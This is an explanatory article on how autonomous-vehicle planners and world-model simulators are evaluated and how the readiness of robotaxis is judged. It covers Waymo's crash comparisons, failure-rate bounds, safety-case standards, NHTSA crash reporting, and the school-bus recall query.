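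Open-loop scores can also make a planner look better than it is. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), driving datasets consist mostly of straight driving, where keeping the current speed is nearly the best plan. A planner that does only this can score well, but it fails where cones close the lane.

*Dash2Sim* ran an open-loop test with OneVL, a model that plans a four-second path from a camera image and the car's motion. Training on 3,732 of the recovered work-zone scenes reduced the model's average displacement error from 1.39 to 0.81 metres and its sideways error from 0.31 to 0.11 metres. Most of the remaining error was therefore along the road, so the model misjudged speed more than position in the lane.

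In a separate comparison, training on Los Angeles alone reduced the ADE to 0.94 metres and improved predictions in 15 of the other 16 cities. Training on ten cities reduced it to 0.82 metres, and adding more made little difference. Training on more than one city helped mainly with predictions more than 1.5 seconds ahead, when the car has to anticipate a lane shift.

Before this training, asking OneVL to reason in words didn't help. It repeatedly wrote that no objects needed attention while it was passing important work-zone objects.

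These results show that OneVL learned to predict human paths more accurately, but not that it could follow such a path, because it didn't drive in the test. PlanTF did drive and gained much less, but the two models are too different to compare directly.

### World models from Waymo and Wayve

Waymo (2026) describes its World Model, which adapts Google DeepMind's general-purpose model Genie 3 to driving and generates camera and lidar data. Its simulated scenes include a tornado, an elephant, a lorry facing the wrong way and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. Engineers can change the car's route, the road layout, the traffic signals and the behaviour of other road users, or describe a scene in words. The model can also convert dashcam video into the data Waymo's sensors would have produced.

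Waymo says reconstructions break down visually when a simulated route differs too much from the recorded one, while its World Model stays realistic. Waymo also acknowledges that longer simulations are harder to keep stable, and it built a more efficient version of the model for them. Stability matters in a work zone because a cone that shifts half a metre during the test can change the correct path.

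Waymo's announcement contains no figures comparing simulated drives with real ones, and none of its examples is a work zone or an officer directing traffic. It also doesn't show that the car handles the generated scenes correctly. About two months after Waymo published a simulated scene of a flooded cul-de-sac, one of its cars detected deep water on a real road and kept going.

Waymo says its software has driven billions of simulated miles, but its vehicles still drove into freeway work zones. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) describes the resulting ban. Waymo hasn't disclosed whether it had simulated similar closures beforehand, so outsiders can't tell whether the test was missing, unrealistic or too easy to pass.

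*GAIA-2* (2025) describes a model from the British developer Wayve that lets engineers control the car's motion, other road users, the surroundings and road features. Its successor, GAIA-3, can create dangerous variations of recorded scenes and show the same scene from another vehicle's cameras. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, Wayve says early studies found that tests in GAIA-3 closely matched results on the road and that the rejection rate for synthetic tests fell fivefold. A lower rejection rate means fewer unusable tests, but it doesn't show that the remaining tests predict real failures.

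Wayve is working with the University of Warwick on DriveSafeSim, a UK-funded project to find out whether world models are suitable for formal safety evaluation, EVMagz reports. Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* concludes that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model in safety-critical use.

The models are also becoming more interactive. *BirdDreams* (Dobler, 2026) describes a model from Nvidia and the South Korean university KAIST in which traffic reacts to the car's manoeuvres. However, *WorldLens*, a benchmark that scores driving world models on 24 measures, found that the models often look convincing but fail on geometry, physics and behaviour.

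### Measuring the gap between simulation and the road

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a simulator can mislead developers. A simulator can create false confidence by hiding a failure that would happen on the road, or raise a false alarm by showing one that wouldn't. Of the 235 studies the paper reviews, only 61 reported more than one type of measure, such as both sensor accuracy and driving behaviour.

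Researchers can measure the gap between simulation and reality by giving the same planner real and simulated images of the same drive. In *DecoupleGS* (2026), a planner's average error was 0.76 metres with real images and 0.82 to 1.15 metres with images from four simulators, of which the researchers' own came closest. The test was open-loop, so it measured the effect of the images but not whether simulated traffic would react realistically.

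Waabi compares complete drives instead. Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, describes how the company recreates a real scene in its simulator, runs the same software there and compares the two paths:

realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

Waabi reports a score of 99.7%. If "relative" means relative to the distance driven, a simulated lorry that travels 580 metres in 20 seconds could be about 1.7 metres from its real path. That error may be harmless on an open freeway, but in a work zone it could put the lorry among the cones. The five published examples show lane changes, merging traffic and an exit ramp, so they provide little evidence about work zones.

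For a safety test, it matters most whether the simulator and the road agree on which runs fail. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared them using a small model car on indoor tracks with obstacles. They tested two driving systems in four ways:

- entirely in simulation
- with the real car moving but receiving simulated sensor data
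- in mixed reality, with simulated objects added to the real car's sensor data
- entirely in the real world

On the harder track, a system built as a pipeline failed in four of eight real runs but in none of the eight simulated ones. An end-to-end system did not fail in any of its five real runs but failed five times in simulation. Both systems failed as many times in mixed reality as in the real world. Using the real car with simulated sensor data helped much less, which suggests that the sensor data was the main problem.

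The researchers confirmed this for the pipeline by giving it the true positions of the obstacles. It then completed every run, both in simulation and in reality. With so few runs, a difference as large as 0 of 8 against 4 of 8 would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The end-to-end result is much harder to attribute to chance (*p* ≈ 0.008). However, these tests involved a model car avoiding obstacles indoors, which is very different from a robotaxi responding to an officer.

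Developers can also check whether simulation ranks two software versions correctly. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) calls it a "performance flip" when the version that does better in simulation does worse in reality. A flip could lead a developer to release the worse version.

### The simulated officer

An officer at a junction is harder to simulate than a row of cones, because the correct action depends on what the officer means. In a hand-built simulation, an engineer decides what the officer means and scripts the gestures. The officer might face the car, wave until it moves and raise a palm if it moves too soon. A car that learns these rules can pass every test without learning to interpret real officers, who may wave once and turn to the next lane.

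Suppose 80% of real officers behave like the simulated ones. A car responds correctly in 99.9% of simulated tests but in only half of its encounters with the other 20% of officers. Its success rate on the road is

0.8 × 0.999 + 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ 90%

Running ten times as many simulated tests would measure the 99.9% more precisely, but it wouldn't reveal that the true rate is 90%.

A world model trained on videos of real officers may produce more natural gestures. But these gestures have no predefined meaning that an engineer can look up, so someone has to decide afterwards what each one meant. If the developer uses a vision-language model to do this and the car relies on a similar one, both may misinterpret a gesture in the same way, and the car will pass the test despite its mistake.

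One solution is to have a real police officer control the simulated one. Wearing a headset and motion sensors, the officer could watch the simulated car approach and direct it naturally. The officer would record the intended instruction beforehand, so the test would have a correct answer without a scripted gesture. Zhang and colleagues did something similar when a person in virtual reality played a worker placing cones. At a minute each, 1,000 encounters would take about 17 hours, but if only five officers took part, the results would mostly show how well the car interprets those five officers' signals.

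Developers can also stage the same encounters on a test track and check whether the car makes the same decisions there as in simulation. Mixed reality makes such tests safer. Waabi's *Mixed reality testing pushes the boundaries of AV safety* describes adding simulated objects to the sensor data of a real lorry on a track, including construction zones whose layout can change instantly. Developers could use such a system to have a real officer wave a real car through simulated cross-traffic. The officer would know it was a test, though, and might gesture more clearly than at a busy junction in the rain.

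Testing for some faults doesn't require a realistic simulated officer. To test for the failure behind Waymo's November recall, an engineer could have a simulated officer hold up a palm while a lorry briefly blocks the car's view. The car should stay stopped whether or not the officer looks natural. A simple simulation can find this kind of memory error, but it can't show whether the car would correctly interpret an ambiguous wave from a real person.

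## Judging whether the system is ready and whether a fix worked

A regulator or city reviewing a robotaxi service usually sees its crash rate first. The crash rate is good evidence about ordinary driving, but it can't show whether the cars handle work zones, traffic directors and stopped school buses. These situations make up a small share of all miles, and most failures in them block traffic or break a law without causing a crash.

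### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles there with nobody at the wheel. The table gives crashes per million miles.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
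| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

In the last row, Waymo had about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58.

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, and human drivers' crashes from police records for the same counties. It weights the human crash rate towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because dense areas have more crashes. It also raises the human injury-crash rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report to police. Without that correction, Waymo's injury-crash rate would still be roughly three-quarters lower than the human rate.

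The human figures include drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo says it can't calculate a separate crash rate for attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they cover. To take an invented example, if drunk and distracted drivers covered 10% of the miles and had half the crashes, the other drivers' crash rate would be about 56% of the average (0.5/0.9). Waymo's injury rate would then be about 68% below theirs.

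An outside study supports the main result. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a safety institute funded by US insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. Its researchers read each crash report and judged whether an ordinary person would have called the police. They counted 64 such crashes, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers, and the rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. In Austin, the overall crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but the sample was small. The study still relied on Waymo for the mileage.

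### What the crash rate leaves out

A low overall rate can hide a serious weakness. Suppose work zones make up 1% of a fleet's miles, and the fleet has ten times the human crash rate there but only 18% of it everywhere else. If human drivers have the same rate in both places, the fleet's overall rate compared with theirs is

0.99 × 0.18 + 0.01 × 10 ≈ 0.28

The company could truthfully report 72% fewer crashes than human drivers while its cars were ten times as dangerous near road crews.

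Waymo's comparison also covers only surface streets, because its cars have driven too few freeway miles for a separate result. The comparison therefore provides no evidence about the freeway lane closures that led to the June recall and California's freeway ban. Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles to compare fatal crashes alone.

Waymo includes only crashes in which its own car makes contact with something in the comparison, to match how police records count vehicles. A crash counts if another driver hits a stalled robotaxi, but not if two drivers collide while swerving round one. The comparison also omits the delay a stalled Waymo caused to an ambulance during the San Francisco power cut, and every time a Waymo illegally passed a school bus without hitting anyone.

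Waymo says the comparison isn't meant to establish whether its cars are "safe enough". It makes that decision before each software release, using separate tests and criteria.

### How many clean encounters are enough

To judge one kind of scene, a reviewer has to count how often the cars met it and how often they failed. If a car fails with probability *p* each time, and the encounters are independent, the chance of *n* encounters without a failure is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

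(1 − *p*)*ⁿ* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 encounters without a failure, a reviewer can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 encounters without a failure. The true rate may be much lower than the bound, but showing that would take more data. A single failure raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so the company would need about 47,000 encounters to support the same claim.

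A test track can't supply this many tests. At half an hour each, 30,000 tests would take 15,000 hours. A fleet that met 2,000 stopped school buses a week (an invented figure) would reach 30,000 encounters in 15 school weeks, but children would be getting on and off the buses during the test. Even with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the fleet would illegally pass a bus once every five weeks on average.

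### Thousands of cars with the same software

The 3/*n* rule assumes that each encounter is an independent test, which is rarely true of a fleet. Human drivers have different habits and make different mistakes, but robotaxis in the same fleet tend to make the same ones. If low winter sun hides a bus's flashing lights from one robotaxi's cameras, it will probably hide them from every robotaxi that approaches from the same direction.

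Statisticians allow for this by reducing the number of encounters. If *n* encounters come in groups of *m* similar ones, the effective number is roughly

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *ρ* measures how alike the results in a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose 30,000 encounters consist of 100 visits to each of 300 bus stops. With *ρ* = 0.1, they are worth about 2,750 independent encounters, and the upper bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 900. If every visit to a stop gives the same result, they are worth only 300, and the bound is 1%.

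Each software update raises a similar problem, because a good record with the old version may not carry over to the new one. The release behind Waymo's school-bus recall broke behaviour that had worked before. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman argues that this undermines Waymo's use of its total mileage as evidence, since most of those miles were driven on different software.

Waymo replies that splitting the miles by release would leave too few crashes to compare, and that researchers routinely pool different versions of a safety technology. Pooling is reasonable for estimating how many injuries the service has prevented so far. Koopman's objection is stronger for a decision about next month's software. A developer can still use some of the old evidence by running the new version through replays of past encounters, as long as the replays reproduce whatever the update affects.

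### The argument about unknown situations

Encounter counts don't cover situations the fleet has never met. Developers address these situations in a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use. Two voluntary standards describe much of what a safety case should contain.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with dangers that arise when nothing is broken, such as a car misreading a row of cones while all its sensors are working. It sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. For known hazardous scenarios, such as a missed ramp-closure sign, the developer has to test the car and reduce the risk. The developer also has to search for unknown hazardous scenarios and argue that those still undiscovered pose an acceptably small risk. Evidence can come from varied simulations, from driving that isn't planned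 around particular cases, and from a fall in how often new kinds of case appear. The standard sets no universal figure for an acceptable risk.

UL 4600, a safety standard that Koopman helped write, was first published in 2020. It covers the whole argument that a vehicle with no human driver is safe, including maintenance and remote staff. This argument, called the safety case, must address each subject the standard lists or justify leaving it out. The standard also calls for independent assessment, but it doesn't prescribe particular road tests or a pass mark.

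UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, measurements that can reveal when part of the argument is wrong. A developer might claim that its cars illegally pass a stopped school bus less than once in 10,000 encounters. If monitoring finds three illegal passes in the first 2,000 encounters, the claim is almost certainly false, and the developer has to revise the safety case and decide whether the cars can keep driving near school buses.

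Waymo had monitoring of this kind. According to its recall report to NHTSA, the monitoring picked up the first known event on 22 September 2025, and on 30 October Waymo's Field Safety Committee approved a fix outside the normal release schedule. A reviewer should ask how many events would have made Waymo restrict its cars during those five weeks, and whether it had chosen that number in advance.

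### What companies have to report

The main federal source of data is NHTSA's Standing General Order, which dates from 2021. Companies must report a serious crash on a public road, such as one in which someone died, someone went to hospital or an airbag deployed, if the ADS was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*. These reports are due within five days. Companies must also report some crashes that only damage property, by the 15th of the following month, according to Truck Driver News' *Automated Vehicles Face New Crash Reporting Review*.

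The current version of the crash reporting order took effect on 16 June 2025, according to the Department of Transportation. It was due to expire in April 2026, and NHTSA planned a rule to make it permanent, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*. Until 25 June 2026, the agency took comments on extending and modifying the reporting requirement. Reporting evidently continued after April, because Waymo's comparison uses reports up to the end of June.

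The order has two large gaps. Companies don't have to report a car that passes a stopped school bus, drives into a closed lane or blocks a fire engine unless it crashes. NHTSA opened its first school-bus investigation because of media reports, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Companies also don't have to report how far their cars drive. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily but its competitors don't, so IIHS couldn't calculate the competitors' crash rates. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said the current system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

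California's 2026 rules partly fill the first gap with extra reports on immobilised vehicles and police notices for moving violations. The notices record illegal driving that causes no crash, but only when an officer sees it. The California DMV can also act without waiting for injuries, as it did with its freeway ban.

International rules rely more on approval before a vehicle goes on sale. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep their lane on motorways and can hand control back to a driver, so it doesn't apply to robotaxis. In January 2026, a UN working party agreed on the text of a broader regulation on automated driving. The new regulation combines a safety case with tests, an audit of the developer's safety management and monitoring after approval. The United States lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles and doesn't require UN approval.

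Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a higher standard than the average driver in Waymo's comparison. The government planned to bring the full regulatory system into force in the second half of 2027.

### The school-bus recall query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to find out whether Waymo's school-bus fix had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. NHTSA will also look for the causes of the later incidents. The query can lead to a new or wider recall, but opening it does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed.

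Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and "received no citations since March", according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). NHTSA's public filing marks the total number of incidents as confidential.

The word "most" is weaker evidence than it seems, because the cars have also met more school buses since the fix than before it. If a share *s* of the incidents and a share *e* of the encounters came after the fix, the new failure rate divided by the old one is

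[*s*/(1 − *s*)] × [(1 − *e*)/*e*]

NHTSA's statement is consistent with either a fall or a rise in the failure rate. Suppose 60% of the incidents came after the fix. If 80% of the encounters also came after it, the failure rate fell to 0.375 times its earlier level. If only half of the encounters did, the rate rose to 1.5 times its earlier level.

Waymo's reply is also hard to interpret because a citation requires a camera or a witness, and schools were closed for much of the summer. If cameras and witnesses catch 30% of illegal passes, then after *n* encounters without a citation the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/(0.3*n*), or 10/*n*. The absence of citations since March could be strong evidence if *n* is 30,000, but not if it is 1,000.

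The fix may also have worked for one cause and left others. The recall concerned cars that yielded to a bus and then set off too soon, but Koopman points out that in many of the videos, the car didn't visibly stop or even slow down. He concludes that the stated cause doesn't explain those incidents. In the January incident in Austin, a remote agent's wrong answer also contributed. NHTSA therefore has to sort the later incidents by cause before it can judge the original fix, though the total number of incidents matters more for children's safety.

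### Which denominator would decide it

Waymo and its critics disagree about whether its cars pass school buses more often than human drivers do. The answer depends on the denominator used to calculate the violation rate. The Austin school district had counted 24 Waymo violations by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The same publication's *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses* divides a slightly later count of 25 by about 100 Waymos, while Koopman assumes a fleet of 200.

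| Comparison | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| School Transportation News, violations per vehicle | 1 in 4 | 1 in 263 |
| Koopman, violations per vehicle | About 12% | About 1% |
| National estimate, over the distance Waymo drove in Austin | 24 recorded | Roughly 40 to 80 expected |

After adjusting for distance, Waymo looks about 9 times worse than human drivers in the first row and a little under 2 times worse in the second. Without the adjustment, the ratios are about 65 and 12. A Waymo covers about 69,000 miles a year, roughly seven times as far as a person who drives 10,000.

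The last row uses an estimate, reported by Education Week (2026), that US drivers pass stopped school buses illegally 42 million times a year. They drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so that is one violation per 76,000 miles. Between mid-August and mid-January, 100 to 200 Waymos driving the fleet's average distance would have covered 3 to 6 million miles. At the human rate, that distance would produce 40 to 80 violations. Waymo had fewer recorded violations than that in Austin, but the human rate comes from a survey-based estimate of all violations, whether or not anyone recorded them. The national mileage also includes freeways, where school buses don't stop for children.

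Miles driven and the number of vehicles are poor substitutes for the number of times a car met a stopped school bus and was legally required to stop. States differ on whether oncoming traffic must stop on four-lane or divided roads, so the count has to take the road into account. NHTSA could require Waymo to search its logs for these encounters and report, for each software version, how many there were and how often the car failed. People outside Waymo should check a sample against video from the buses, since a car that didn't recognise a bus may not have logged the encounter.

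The bus cameras could also provide the comparison with human drivers. In the January incident, NTSB investigators counted six vehicles that passed the bus, five of them with human drivers. If reviewers also counted the vehicles that stopped and waited, across several thousand bus stops, they could compare robotaxis with human drivers at the same places and times.

Koopman also cites an Austin police official's figure that about 98% of drivers who got a school-bus ticket in the autumn didn't get a second one, while Waymo's cars continued to commit violations. This is weak evidence that the tickets taught drivers anything, because by his own estimate only about 1% of drivers got a ticket at all, so few would have got a second one even if they had learned nothing from the first. The comparison is still fair in one respect, because Waymo can correct all its cars at once, which a city can't do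 with its drivers.

### Whether to keep driving until the fix works

The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were picking up and dropping off children. Waymo declined, and the district's police chief said the company disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk. By contrast, Waymo had restricted driving in freeway construction zones until it had a fix.

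Koopman thinks Waymo should have stayed away from school buses. He thinks a robotaxi has to be as safe as a careful, competent driver in every kind of situation, and that a good average doesn't excuse failing at something such a driver finds easy. When a reader objected that fewer deaths overall might justify rare errors, Koopman answered that the net effect on safety won't be clear for years, and that the public will judge robotaxis incident by incident anyway.

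Waymo defends its record by pointing to the injuries it prevents. It told Education Week that the school-bus events had caused no collisions and that it was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. It also cites a RAND study which found that deploying automated vehicles when they are only slightly safer than people prevents more harm than waiting for much better ones. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* makes a similar case and puts Waymo's serious-injury rate at about a tenth of the rate for human drivers.

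A rough calculation gives Waymo's argument some support. Suppose 200 Waymos in Austin drive a quarter of their miles during school-bus hours, or about 67,000 miles a week. Waymo's crash rates for Austin imply that people driving those miles instead would have about 0.18 more injury crashes a week, or one every five or six weeks. The district was recording about one illegal pass a week. Counting injuries alone, taking the cars off the road during those hours would prevent more harm than it caused only if at least one in six illegal passes hurt someone, which is very unlikely. IIHS's result for Austin suggests that the benefit of keeping the cars running may be smaller, and many people would give an injured child more weight than a bruised driver.

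Waymo could have restricted how its cars operated near school buses without stopping the whole service. Koopman notes that school districts publish their bus stops and times, and that Austin has had a bus-tracking app since 2016. Waymo could have routed its cars around active stops, or had them treat every stopped school bus as if it were loading. Either restriction would have delayed passengers by a few minutes and kept nearly all of the safety benefit. The case for such restrictions is strong even if Waymo's crash figures are entirely right.

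Missy Cummings called for regulation of remote assistance after the San Francisco power cut. A crash rate barely measures how well remote assistance works, so a reviewer who accepts her argument would also ask for the remote agents' error rate on questions about school buses.

Koopman also proposes a federal test of basic road rules and a points system like the one for human drivers, in which repeated violations would force a company to stop or restrict its cars. A basic test would catch a car that can't recognise a stop arm at all, but it would miss a failure that happens once in 1,000 encounters. The points limit would have to account for fleet size, because 200 Waymos drive about as far as 1,400 people, and a limit meant for one driver would eventually suspend even a very safe large fleet. Regulators could instead limit violations per encounter, but they could enforce this only if companies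 had to report their encounters.
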